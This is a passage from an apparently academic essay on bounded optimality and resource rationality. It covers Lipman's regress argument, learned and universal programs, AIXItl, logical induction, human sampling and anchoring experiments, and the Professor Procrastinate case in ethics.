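Lipman argues that the regress ends if one describes the agent's options fully enough. His construction begins with the available actions, such as the two payments. The person is uncertain about the values of these actions, so the next set of options adds every procedure for reducing that uncertainty, including the test. They are also uncertain about these procedures, so a third set adds ways of investigating them, including the manual. Lipman then asks whether this ever produces a complete set, one that already contains every way of resolving the uncertainty about its own members.

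The finite levels are usually not enough. For example, a procedure that performs a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end does not belong to any finite level. Lipman therefore adds further levels after the infinite sequence and proves that the set eventually stops growing. The proof assumes a limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can use. Without this limit, every set of possibilities would lead to a larger set of questions about them, and the process would never end.

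Lipman thinks that once the set is complete, we have to assume the agent chooses the option it perceives as best, because only a whim could explain any other choice. We can then consistently model a limited agent as choosing its procedure optimally. The agent need not think through any of the levels, because the economist constructs them.

This stops the regress for a theorist who wants to describe an agent, but it does not help anyone find a good program. As Lipman points out, the proof does not show how to construct the complete set, and it takes the agent's perceptions as given even if they are completely wrong. Someone who believes every number ending in 7 is prime, and so takes the $100 without testing, could satisfy Lipman's condition. Their choice is optimal only in their own view, whereas bounded optimality depends on what a program actually earns on average.

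### Paying for the search once

Definition 6 (bounded-optimal program) requires the agent to run the best program but not to find it. The mail sorter never compares sequences of networks. Step 2 of the objection is therefore a problem for whoever or whatever produced the program.

Das thinks it makes more sense for a designer to solve one hard problem than for the agent to solve one before every decision. If a better program costs $1,000 to find and earns an extra $5 per decision, it pays for itself after 200 decisions. Chess players do something similar when they prepare for a game. Orton (2023), in *Computationally bounded rationality from three perspectives*, models players who memorize strong moves in advance but can remember only a limited number. An oracle supplies the moves, so the model leaves out the work of finding them.

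Das says the burden of rationality has shifted to the designer, "but the burden still exists". Human designers, like agents, have limited time and must decide how long to search for the best program. For any reasonably complex problem, they may be unable to find it, or to prove that it is the best if they do.

Das illustrates this with an agent that must make 100 yes-or-no predictions from numerical data. It learns the right answer after each prediction and earns 1 if it was correct. Full Bayesian updating would take too much computation. Many standard learning methods would work, but none is clearly the best across different domains. Das recommends using the best known program, which he describes as the one we would choose to make our own decisions in that area. This is sensible advice, but the best known program may be far from the best possible one, and it changes whenever someone thinks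 of a better one.

Evolution is different because it does not make decisions. Nobody has to justify the procedure by which natural selection produced a program, so the regress stops there. But selection only favours whatever did better than the alternatives that happened to arise, which may be far from the best program. Das mentions only as a possibility that human brains are near-optimal for their environment.

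### Learning a program that is nearly as good

A designer who cannot calculate the best program may be able to learn one that is almost as good. Russell and Subramanian show this for their machine with decision rules and deadlines. A learning algorithm uses practice problems to learn one rule for each possible run time and estimate each rule's quality. The designer then uses these estimates to build a sequence of rules in the usual way.

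A learned rule may be worse than the best rule with the same run time, by up to ε. The estimate of its quality may also be wrong, by up to ε_q. Theorem 7 in their paper limits the total loss of the learned program ℓ:

V(ℓ_opt) − V(ℓ) ≤ ε + 2ε_q.

The estimation error counts twice because the designer may underestimate a better sequence and also overestimate the one they choose. If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. On the three-rule machine, where the best program earns 0.25, the learned program would earn at least 0.21.

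The bound can fail if the practice problems are misleading. If each rule exceeds its error limit with probability at most δ, and each estimate with probability at most δ_q, Russell and Subramanian give the probability that the bound holds as more than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in the best program. It seems safer to count the estimates for all the candidate rules, because a large overestimate of any one of them could lead the designer to choose it. With 40 candidates and rewards between 0 and 1, a standard statistical bound suggests that each rule needs about 38,000 practice problems for its estimate to be within 0.01 of the true value with 99.9% probability. The chance that any of the 40 estimates is further off would then be at most 4%. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many problems.

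Someone still has to choose the learning algorithm and decide how much practice is enough, so learning moves the regress to a new decision. But that decision matters less, because the designer can know the maximum loss in advance without knowing what the ideal rule looks like, and can reduce it with more practice. This assumes that the practice problems come from the same source as the real ones, and that the designer already knows the run times and the deadline probabilities.

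All of this practice takes place before the machine starts work. Russell and Subramanian note that an agent that has to learn while it works may not have a stable best program, at least if its program is too small. The program might have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete.

### Allowing for a faster machine

Russell and Subramanian also propose a looser standard. Computer scientists rarely look for the fastest possible sorting program. They are usually satisfied if a program's run time on long lists is at most a constant multiple of any rival's. Asymptotic bounded optimality allows a similar constant factor in the speed of the machine. Let kM be a version of machine M that is k times as fast, and let V\*(ℓ, M, n) be the lowest value that program ℓ earns in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that,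 for every rival program ℓ′ and every n greater than n₀,

V\*(ℓ, kM, n) ≥ V\*(ℓ′, M, n).

The factor applies to the machine rather than the time allowed, because giving a program longer to run doesn't help if the deadline stays the same.

This standard lets a designer build one program for all deadlines, using a construction by Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein from 1991. The designer finds the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. The machine runs these programs one after another until the deadline arrives. On the three-rule machine, no rule finishes within 1 second, rule 1 is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and rule 3 is best for 8 seconds. The universal program therefore runs rule 1 twice, then rule 3.

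It needs a machine at most four times as fast to match the best program for any particular deadline. Suppose that program finishes at time t. The first deadline in the doubling series that is at least t is less than 2t. The programs for this deadline and all the earlier ones take less than 2t + t + t/2 + …, which adds up to 4t. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program has therefore run all of them by time t. (If the programs for the separate deadlines are themselves only asymptotically bounded-optimal, the factor of 4 multiplies the largest of their own constants.)

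The following values are calculated from the three-rule example, with a deadline equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds.

| Machine | Universal program | Best program for that machine |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Four times as fast | 0.55 | 0.58 |

On the fast machine, the universal program earns more than twice as much as any program can earn on the original machine. But on the original machine it earns about a third less than the best program, because rule 3 never finishes in time. In Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting simulation, the universal program on a machine four times as fast also had higher throughput and accuracy than the best sequence on the original machine, at every arrival rate they tried.

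If delay reduces utility and there is no signal to act, the universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian have it stop when an answer reaches an aspiration level, which equals the quality that the best program would reach, but someone has to work out that level first.

With this construction, the designer no longer needs to know how likely each deadline is, but still needs a good program for each fixed deadline, so the regress remains. The definition sets no upper limit on k. Even the chess program that takes 10⁵⁰ times too long satisfies a version of the definition that uses average values against perfect opponents, because it would play perfectly on a machine 10⁵⁰ times as fast. Russell and Subramanian accept that the standard means little if k is enormous.

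### Trying every program up to a certain length

AIXItl, Hutter's time-bounded version of AIXI, avoids the problem of choosing a program by trying every program up to l bits long (Hutter, 2003, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*). Before each action, it runs each program for up to t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the total reward it would go on to earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

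A bad program could be selected by outputting an absurdly high estimate. To prevent this, AIXItl first searches all proofs of a certain length, l_P, and keeps only the programs it proves never overestimate their true expected reward under the universal prior. Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program that passes this check and stays within the length and time limits.

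AIXItl takes time proportional to t · 2^l to choose each action. If l is 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word in plain text, there are roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs to run. At a millionth of a second each, choosing one action would take about 3 million times the age of the universe, and every extra bit doubles the time. AIXItl checks the proofs only once, in time proportional to l_P² · 2^(l_P), but this usually takes even longer than choosing the actions, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program.

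The guarantee is also limited because it compares estimates of reward, not the rewards that programs actually earn. The comparison leaves out any program that acts well but has no short proof of its worth. Hutter doubts that very capable programs could choose good actions without some justification for them, but he admits that turning this justification into an estimate might take too long.

AIXItl is not bounded-optimal either. It uses about 2^l times as much computation as the programs it is compared with, so it exceeds their time limit, t. Hutter says the ideal would be a program that runs within time t and is at least as good as every other such program in every situation, but that it may not exist.

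AIXItl stops the regress once someone has chosen l, t and l_P. The algorithm is short, and nobody has to find a good program to give it. But at any useful settings it needs far more computation than any real machine could provide.

### Resisting cheap strategies

A more modest standard requires only that no strategy that takes little computation can keep taking advantage of the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed one for beliefs about mathematics in *Logical Induction* (2016). Each day, the agent sets prices for tickets that pay $1 if a particular mathematical statement is true. A trader is a program that buys and sells tickets at these prices. The agent fails the standard if some polynomial-time trader could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

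Suppose that each day the agent sets a price of 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a new remote digit of π is a 7. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader that sells one ticket a day would gain an average of 10 cents per ticket, and its total gain would grow without limit. To pass the test, the agent has to lower its price towards 10 cents, but it does not have to calculate the digits first. This partly answers Savage's question.

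Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer extend the idea from beliefs to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). For each decision, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. Its rivals are programs that need little computation, and each recommends an option and predicts the reward. The agent's estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. If a rival keeps predicting more than the agent expects to get, the agent has to keep testing the rival's recommendations, and can reject them only if the rewards fall short of the predictions. The agent thus rules out inflated estimates through experience, whereas AIXItl uses proofs.

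These standards stop the regress because they never require the agent to find the best program, and both papers describe algorithms that meet them. However, they only guarantee good results in the long run, so an agent can meet them even if it does worse than an easily computed strategy for any finite length of time. Someone also has to decide which strategies count as easy to compute, and both algorithms use more computation than any single strategy they have to resist. The agent that learns by testing recommendations also has to follow some bad advice to learn that it is bad, which carries the same danger as BayesExp's exploration.

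## Human learners and the use of limited minds

People, like the mail sorter, can run a good program without having found it themselves. But nobody has a specification of the human brain, and the brain changes as a person learns, so it is harder to tell how well someone is using the brain they have.

Take a chess beginner who never gives up a piece unless she can see mate. The table gives invented average scores against club players.

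| Policy | In her first year | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Never give up a piece unless you can see mate | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Calculate any promising sacrifice | 0.30 | 0.65 |

In her first year, the rule is the better of the two policies she can follow. Five years later it gives her better results than it used to, but her regret for following it has risen from 0 to 0.15 because she can now calculate well enough to do better. To judge whether she was right to decline a sound sacrifice, an observer would need to know how far ahead she can calculate. Rules like this also suit beginners because they are quick to learn. *Learning From Small Samples* (Simsek and Buckmann, 2015) shows that a few examples are enough for substantial progress in learning simple decision rules.

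### The steps of resource-rational analysis

Resource rationality is the idea that people make the best use of limited cognitive resources. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn it into a method with five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and the ideal solution.
2. State which algorithms the mind might use to approximate that solution, what they cost in time and effort, and how much extra accuracy is worth.
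3. Find the algorithm in this set that strikes the best balance between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they differ, revise the problem or the assumed limits and start again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

The third step uses a version of the general formula for relative optimality:

h⋆ ∈ argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost(h)] : h ∈ H_B }.

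H_B is the set of heuristics that a brain B can carry out, u(result) is the utility of the resulting decision, and the cost is what the person could have done with the same time and effort. This definition is close to Russell and Subramanian's definition of a bounded-optimal program, but with a brain in place of a computer and the cost of thinking counted separately. Lieder and Griffiths start with a definition that covers a whole life, then assume that life divides into separate episodes so that they can analyse one decision at a time.

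They add a version for people who don't know their environment, which averages the same quantity over the environments that fit the person's information. A beginner whose first ten opponents all fell for one trap may therefore be following the best heuristic for her evidence if she sets the trap again, even if it fails against the eleventh.

Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, development and learning have already found good heuristics for most decisions, though not perfect ones, since those processes have limits too. They say it is too early to know how resource-rational people really are. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that their method sometimes turns into the claim that people are resource-rational, and wants the two kept completely separate. In their reply to commentators, Lieder and Griffiths describe resource-rational analysis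 as an advance in method. Rahnev's distinction matters for the experiments because a model can correctly predict the direction in which behaviour changes even if people fall well short of the best achievable policy.

A betting task that Lieder describes in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* illustrates these steps. A person chooses among seven bets whose payoffs are hidden until uncovered. Uncovering a payoff costs the equivalent of 1 cent, the highest payoff is 25 cents, and one outcome is much more likely than the others. A computer search for the best heuristic found one that psychologists had not previously described. A person using it checks only the payoffs for the most likely outcome and takes the first bet that offers about 16 cents or more. A simpler case shows where such a threshold comes from. If payoffs were spread evenly from 0 to 25 cents and the most likely outcome were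 certain, uncovering another payoff would be worth the 1 cent only if the best payoff so far was below about 18 cents. In a later experiment, people used the new heuristic very often in the environments where it was the best one.

### Deciding on one or a few samples

Suppose a driver can reach the airport by a bridge or a tunnel. She knows roughly how the traffic varies, but calculating the probability that the bridge is faster would take too long. She could instead imagine one possible state of the traffic, drawn at random according to how likely it is, and take whichever route is faster in that state. In *One and Done*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) call each imagined state a sample and ask how many samples a person should draw before deciding.

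If the bridge is faster with probability p, a driver who draws one sample and follows it is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 0.7, she is right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who knows p and always takes the bridge. The difference is smaller when p is near 0.5, because no amount of thought helps much, or near 1, because a single sample almost always gives the right answer.

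The next table applies their model to a person who earns $1 for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one. It assumes that each sample takes one second and that all values of p are equally likely.

| Samples per decision | Right answers | Earned in 1,000 seconds if acting takes 1 second | If acting takes 10 seconds | If acting takes 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $500 | $50.00 | $8.33 |
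| 1 | 67% | $333 | $60.61 | $10.93 |
| 3 | 70% | $175 | $53.85 | $11.11 |
| 9 | 73% | $73 | $38.28 | $10.54 |

Even a full calculation would be right only 75% of the time, so the first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. If acting takes one second, the person should not stop to think, because even a perfect answer every two seconds would earn only $500. One sample is best when acting takes ten seconds, and three are best when it takes a minute. If a mistake loses as much as a right answer earns, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best for any action that takes less than about ten times as long as a sample. They reach similar conclusions for people who stop early when their samples agree, and for choices among as many as 32 options. Taking many samples is worthwhile only when each takes very little time compared with acting.

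People often seem to decide this way. Vul and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 100 people who learned to sort items into two categories. The group's average answers matched an ideal Bayesian model that weighs every possible sorting rule, but each person's answers looked as if they came from only one or a few rules.

If people choose how many samples to draw, they should draw more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this with 25 earlier studies in which people repeatedly chose between two options. People in such studies often choose each option about as often as it pays off. Someone who relied on one sample would do the same, although always choosing the better option earns more. Vul and colleagues estimated how many samples people had used from how strongly they favoured the better option. The estimates rose with the stakes (correlation 0.61, 95% confidence interval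 0.28 to 0.81). This evidence is only suggestive, because the studies differed in many other ways and people may concentrate harder when there is more money to win. There is also little reason to save time by sampling in this task, since anyone who has noticed which option pays more often can just keep choosing it.

A person who can imagine only a few outcomes also has to imagine the right ones. Lieder derives that the best way to estimate an action's value from a few samples is to imagine each outcome o in proportion to

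p(o) × |u(o) − ū|,

where p(o) is its probability, u(o) its utility and ū the average utility of past experience. Suppose one outcome has a 1% chance and lies 100 units from the average, while the other has a 99% chance and lies 1 unit from it. The products are 1 and 0.99, so the person should imagine the rare outcome about half the time, and then give it less weight to compensate. With only a few samples, this correction is incomplete. The theory therefore predicts that people overestimate how often extreme events happen, and by more the more extreme the event is. Lieder's data fit this prediction, though so would almost any theory in which dramatic events come to mind easily.

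### Anchors, time and errors

In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. When people then estimated the number of countries, their answers were biased towards the number on the wheel. Tversky and Kahneman explained this as anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from an anchor and stop adjusting too soon.

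Stopping early can be sensible if each adjustment takes time. Suppose the anchor is 20 minutes from the truth and each adjustment removes a tenth of the remaining error. Each minute of error costs 10 points, and each adjustment takes time worth 4 points. The first adjustment gains 20 points, but the seventeenth would gain only 3.7, so the best plan is to stop after 16 and accept an error of 3.7 minutes. If time is worth twice as much, it is best to stop after nine adjustments, with 7.7 minutes of error left. (The model that psychologists tested is less tidy, since its adjustments are partly random, but they also gain less and less as the influence of the anchor fades.)

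Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people adjust an initial estimate less when time is penalized and more when errors are penalized. Participants saw when someone had arrived at a bus stop, along with the timetable and examples of earlier departures, and predicted when that person would get on a bus. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. In some rounds participants lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. Every participant completed rounds with both penalties, with each one alone, and with neither. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first experiment and kept the 24 who understood the task. For the second, they recruited 60 and kept 43, and they supplied an anchor by first asking whether the person would leave before or after a certain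 time.

| What cost points | Adjustment from people's own anchors | Adjustment from supplied anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Neither time nor errors | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

The percentages show how far people moved from the anchor towards the right answer. In both experiments, they moved further when they lost points for errors and less far when they lost points for taking longer, as the theory predicts.

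However, the results do not show that people adjusted by the best amount. When people lost points only for taking time, the best response was to click anywhere immediately, but they still moved 20% to 25% of the way. They may have cared about being right even when it earned no points. The percentages also exaggerate people's errors, because the right answer on each trial was partly random and even an ideal predictor would have missed some of its variation. Lieder and colleagues point out that with only two levels of each penalty, they could not tell whether people adjust gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

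More recent evidence casts doubt on the mechanism. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, published in December 2025, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested whether people who have less time to adjust give estimates closer to the anchor. They ran four studies with 898 people in total and could not confirm that they do. Anchoring disappeared in two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two answers to allow faster responses. Röseler and colleagues preregistered their studies and had a much larger sample than the bus experiments, so their result deserves more weight on whether people adjust step by step from an anchor. They did not vary the penalty for errors, so people may still put more effort into an estimate when accuracy matters more, even if they do not adjust step by step from an anchor.

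### How close people come to the best

In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022), Callaway and colleagues made each step of people's thinking visible. They asked people to choose a route through a network of locations with hidden rewards. People could click on a location to reveal its reward, but each click had a cost. This let the researchers compare people's clicks with those of an optimal planner that weighs the cost of looking further against the chance of finding a better route.

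Like the person with the 500-digit number, such a planner looks further only if the expected gain outweighs the effort of looking. Suppose a traveller must take one of two roads, each equally likely to lead to a reward of 10 or −10. Looking at the end of one road raises the expected reward from 0 to 5. Looking at the other as well adds nothing, because the first look already determines which road to take.

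Callaway and colleagues found that familiar planning heuristics, such as always exploring the most promising route first, are nearly optimal in some environments and poor in others. People changed their strategies to suit the environment, and the optimal planner described their behaviour better than any single heuristic. But their behaviour also differed from the planner's in systematic ways, perhaps because the model left out some of their limits.

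Lieder reports that people choosing between bets are on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be, even in a task where the costs of looking are explicit. These findings depend on identifying the right costs, and psychologists have to guess them in experiments where people think without clicking.

### A limit that does not explain people's mistakes

One popular guess is that the limit is on policy complexity, the amount of information a person's actions carry about the situation. Someone who presses the same key whatever she sees has a policy complexity of zero. Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman proposed that people maximise reward subject to a limit on this quantity.

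Fang and Sims tested the idea in *Computationally Rational Reinforcement Learning*, using data from an experiment that Anne Collins and Michael Frank published in 2012. In the experiment, 78 people saw one picture at a time and pressed one of three keys. Each picture had one correct key, which never changed within a block, and people learned it by trial and error. A block contained two to six different pictures, each shown 9 to 15 times. People learned more slowly when a block had more pictures.

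Policy complexity cannot explain this, because the best policy for six pictures is hardly more complex than the best policy for three. With three pictures and a different key for each, the best policy has a complexity of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. With six pictures and two for each key, the complexity is the same because there are still only three keys. Someone with enough capacity for three pictures should therefore manage six just as well. Fang and Sims estimated that the complexity of people's actual policies fell as the number of pictures rose, when it should have stayed near its limit.

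They suggest also counting the information needed to recognise the pictures. Distinguishing six equally common pictures takes log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for three. With this included, the total information the best policy requires rises with the number of pictures, while the estimated total for people levels off or grows much more slowly.

The evidence against policy complexity as the only limit is stronger than the evidence for a recognition cost. A model with one fixed trade-off between reward and policy complexity had a squared error of 0.256 against people's learning curves. Allowing a different trade-off for each number of pictures reduced the error to 0.083, without a recognition cost. The two models with a recognition cost also used a different trade-off for each number of pictures, and their errors were 0.078 and 0.089. Nearly all of the improvement therefore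 came from letting the trade-off vary. However, the recognition cost offers a reason why larger sets are harder, which the model without it lacks.

### Giving up reward to learn faster

People can get better at using their limited minds. In three experiments Lieder describes, people who at first thought too little for the task learned to think more, those who thought too much learned to think less, and people learned to choose among strategies according to the situation. An agent's resource rationality can therefore rise even if its speed and memory stay the same.

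But people sometimes seem to think too long even in simple tasks. When they judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they would earn the most per second by adding up the evidence for each side and stopping when the difference passes a certain threshold. Lieder and Griffiths cite research that found people gather more evidence than this before they answer.

Answering slowly may be worth some lost reward if it helps the learner improve. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* (2023), by Masís and colleagues, examines this in rats that learned to recognise visual objects for a reward. Early in training, the rats responded more slowly than would have maximised their reward at their current skill level. Looking at the objects for longer helped them learn faster, and over the whole of training their strategy earned close to the highest possible total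 reward. Their response times also depended on how much there was still to learn, as one would expect if they were slow for the sake of learning and not just because the task was hard for them.

The chess beginner faces the same choice. Suppose she would keep scoring 0.40 points per game with her rule, while by calculating she would score 0.30 per game for the first 100 games and 0.65 after that. Over 100 games, she scores 40 points with the rule and 30 by calculating. Over 200 games, she scores 80 with the rule and 95 by calculating. She should start calculating now if she expects to play more than 140 games. Given the same abilities today, the rule can be her best policy for the next game but a poor one for the next five years.

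### Limits that change with practice

By practising, the chess player changes the set of policies available to her. Musslick and Masís, in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, write this as

Bₜ₊₁ = L(cₜ, Bₜ, E).

Bₜ stands for the limits of a person's mind at time t, cₜ for what the person thinks about or practises, E for the environment, and L for the effect of learning. Russell and Subramanian's definition keeps the machine fixed, but here choosing what kind of machine to become is part of the problem. Musslick and Masís cite research in which training helped people do two tasks at once, apparently because their brains came to represent the tasks separately. People can also hold more in working memory by grouping visual features, but they then recall each feature less precisely.

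Musslick and Masís go further and argue that some limits are themselves good solutions. The brain has billions of neurons working in parallel, so it is strange that nobody can follow two conversations at once. A separate language system for each ear might make this possible, but a single system that handles all speech learns faster. People need to learn a language quickly and seldom need to understand two speakers at once, so a single system is probably the better choice. They often need to recognise faces, places and objects at the same time, and the brain has more specialised systems for these.

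In simulations, neural networks that share resources between tasks learn faster but do worse at performing the tasks at the same time, which supports the general trade-off. The application to language is more speculative. Musslick and Masís accept that other limits, such as working memory, need their own explanations, and that nobody yet knows how these fit with limits on the brain's structure or energy supply.

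### Whether a small memory helps children

In *Maturational Constraints on Language Learning* (1990), the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed the "less is more" hypothesis, that children learn languages better than adults partly because they can take in less at a time. A child who remembers only pieces of what she hears has fewer possible patterns to compare, and may find it easier to notice that a particular ending marks the plural. An adult who remembers whole phrases has to search among many more combinations. Newport's evidence included deaf people who had learned American Sign Language at different ages. Those who had started earlier used its grammar better, even when everyone had decades of experience. This shows that age matters, but it doesn't establish that memory is the reason, because children differ from adults in many other ways.

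Jeffrey Elman seemed to provide more direct evidence in *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). He trained a network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language, some with clauses inside other clauses. The network failed when he trained it on the full language from the start. It succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded on the full language when he limited its memory at first and then increased it. Unlike Newport, Elman could change the memory and keep everything else the same.

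Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not reproduce the advantage. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), they found that similar networks learned such languages without simplified sentences or a limited memory. Starting small hindered learning as they made the language more like English by restricting which words could sensibly go together. Those restrictions gave a network clues about how words far apart in a sentence were related, but only sufficiently complex sentences contained those clues.

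Elman's result therefore depended on details of his setup and only weakly supports the claim about children. Rohde and Plaut do not refute that claim either, since a network that predicts words from an artificial language is a very simplified model of a child. The theory behind the claim is plausible enough, because a smaller class of policies often does better with limited data, as the comparison between guessing 0 and using the sample mean showed. But a restriction helps only if it removes more misleading patterns than useful ones, and the simulations give conflicting results on whether a small memory does this for language.

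### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

The designer of a learning machine knows its speed and memory and usually chooses the reward it should maximise, but psychologists have to infer a person's limits and goals from the same behaviour they are trying to explain. A mail sorter that kept adjusting when errors carried no penalty would have the wrong program, whereas people who did so in the bus experiment were either wasting points or pursuing a goal that the experimenters had not rewarded.

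A designer can also retrain the same machine from the same starting point with different data or a different amount of memory, as Elman did with his network. Researchers can't restart a person's learning in this way, so they have to compare different people, who also differ in everything else that comes with age and experience. This makes it much harder to separate the effect of a person's learning algorithm from that of their data.

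The distinction between a learning algorithm and the policy it produces is also less clear in people. Developers can stop training a neural network and test it with its parameters fixed, but a person learns from taking a test, so measuring the chess beginner's current ability slightly changes how she will play afterward.

Thinking also has different drawbacks for machines and people. A machine mostly uses time and electricity, which a designer can price. A person also gets bored and tired, but Musslick and Masís cite work suggesting that people can find effort rewarding in itself, which might help explain why some spend years learning the piano. If the chess player enjoys calculating, a model that treats every minute of it as a loss will set her stopping time too early.

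## Which limits may count in an agent's favour

A verdict of relative optimality depends on a list of limits, and the definition does not say what may go on the list. This opens the way to an objection. Suppose a chess player resigns every game on her first move. She always scores 0, and almost any other way of playing would do better. But if the list includes enough facts about her, such as her habits and the exact state of her brain, then resigning is the only thing she could have done, and her regret is zero. The same reasoning works for anyone:

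1. An agent is rational if its policy is at least as good as any other policy its limits allow.
2. A full enough description of the agent's limits leaves only the policy it actually follows.
3. Every policy is the best in a class that contains nothing else.
4. Every agent is therefore rational, whatever it does.

In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article on resource rationality, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argue that a brain's architecture constrains everything it does, so "in the limit, the claim" that the brain makes the best use of its limited resources "is meaningless."

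Step 3 is true, and the problem comes from combining steps 1 and 2. Step 1 is plausible only if the limits are fixed before anyone looks at what the agent does, but in step 2 they are chosen afterwards to match its behaviour. Whether a policy is "best in the class Π" depends on the class as well as the policy. Most policies fail this test if Π is fixed first, but the agent's policy can't fail if it is the only one in Π. In the two-state environment, always taking the same action is the best policy for an agent that can neither remember nor randomise, but a poor one for an agent that could toss a coin. Whether the policy counts as best therefore depends on whether the agent really can't randomise.

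One can also get this result without restricting the class of policies, by assuming that following any policy except the agent's own takes unbearable effort. A dogmatic prior has much the same effect because it makes every alternative look disastrous.

### What the agent or its designer cannot change

One proposal is to count only the limits that the agent cannot change. This requires a definition of "cannot", because if the state of the chess player's brain settles what she does next, then in one sense she can't do anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a more useful definition by Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith). An agent is able now to do something later if she would do it, supposing that she wanted to now. The chess player's habit of resigning doesn't count as a limit, because she would play on if she wanted to, but her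 inability to see eight moves ahead does, because wanting to see them wouldn't help.

What an agent can change also depends on the date. Suppose a student has an exam on Friday and does not revise. A week's revision would have earned her 80 marks. Without it, she can get 45 by starting with the questions she knows best, or 30 by answering in order and running out of time. On Friday she can't recall what she never learned, so the best policy open to her scores 45. On Monday the best one scored 80. If she gets 30, she has lost 35 marks by not revising and 15 by poor exam technique, and her ignorance excuses only the 35, and only if we are judging what she did on Friday. (These figures count nothing except marks. If she spent the week looking after a sick parent, not revising may have been the right choice.)

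A tired pilot is a harder case. Suppose a captain at the end of a long night flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious error if he lands the plane, while his rested first officer has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The captain can't make himself alert by wanting to, so his tiredness counts as a limit. But it doesn't excuse a bad landing, because the best policy for a tired captain is to hand over the controls. If he flies as if he were rested, he makes the same mistake as the chess beginner who copies a grandmaster, because he follows a policy that suits someone more capable.

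Lieder and Griffiths make a similar point about memory. A technique designed for people who can hold seven items in mind might be disastrous for someone who can hold only four. They treat a person's limits as fixed when looking for the best heuristic, but note that exhaustion can change those limits enough to require a new analysis.

The captain should do the same thing in the cockpit whether he is tired because he went to a party or because his airline gave him an impossible roster. The cause does matter for earlier decisions. The captain who went to a party should have gone to bed, while the airline that set an impossible roster should have written a better one.

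This suggests counting whatever limits the designer cannot change. Bounded optimality does this by holding only the machine fixed. A bad program therefore does not excuse a bad result, even though the agent that runs it could not have replaced it. The rule suits machines and rosters, which somebody chose, better than it suits people, because evolution does not make choices, and parents and teachers control only some of what a child becomes able to do. Lieder and Griffiths also mention the question of whether evolution should have given people better brains, but answering it would evaluate the brain rather than the person using it.

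Computing power that is for sale is not a fixed limit under either rule. Doubling the speed of the three-rule machine raised the best program's earnings from 0.25 to 0.455 per problem. Suppose an agent can rent the faster machine for 0.1 per problem. It would then keep 0.355, so if it stays on the slow machine it loses 0.105 per problem, even if it runs the best program for that machine. Renting stops being worthwhile when the price exceeds 0.205. The limits that count here are the price of the faster machine and the agent's budget. If the program could have ordered the faster machine itself, failing to do so is a fault in the program. If only the owner could, the fault is the owner's. (Deciding whether to rent also takes computation, which brings back the regress objection.)

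### Professor Procrastinate

Failings that an agent can foresee in itself are harder to deal with. Philosophers have argued for decades about Professor Procrastinate, a case that Jackson and Pargetter (1986) made famous in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. Goldman had described a similar case in 1978. An editor invites Procrastinate to review a book, and he is the best person to do it. If he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, although nothing prevents him from doing so. The values in the table are invented.

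| What Procrastinate does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines, so that someone less expert writes it | 6 |
| Accepts and never writes it | 0 |

Actualists think Procrastinate should decline because accepting would actually lead to the worst outcome, while possibilists think he should accept because accepting is part of the best course he could follow. The beginner's knight sacrifice is similar, except that the beginner can't find the necessary follow-up moves, while Procrastinate is able to write a review.

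Possibilism gives bad results when the stakes are high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version of the case in which a student needs Procrastinate's comments on a paper before a job talk. If he agrees and does nothing, the student will get no job offers and commit suicide. Possibilism still implies that he ought to agree, though a friend who knew him well would surely tell him to decline.

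Possibilists reply that the best advice is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left. Possibilists can also say that Procrastinate has a conditional duty to decline, given that he won't do what he unconditionally ought to do.

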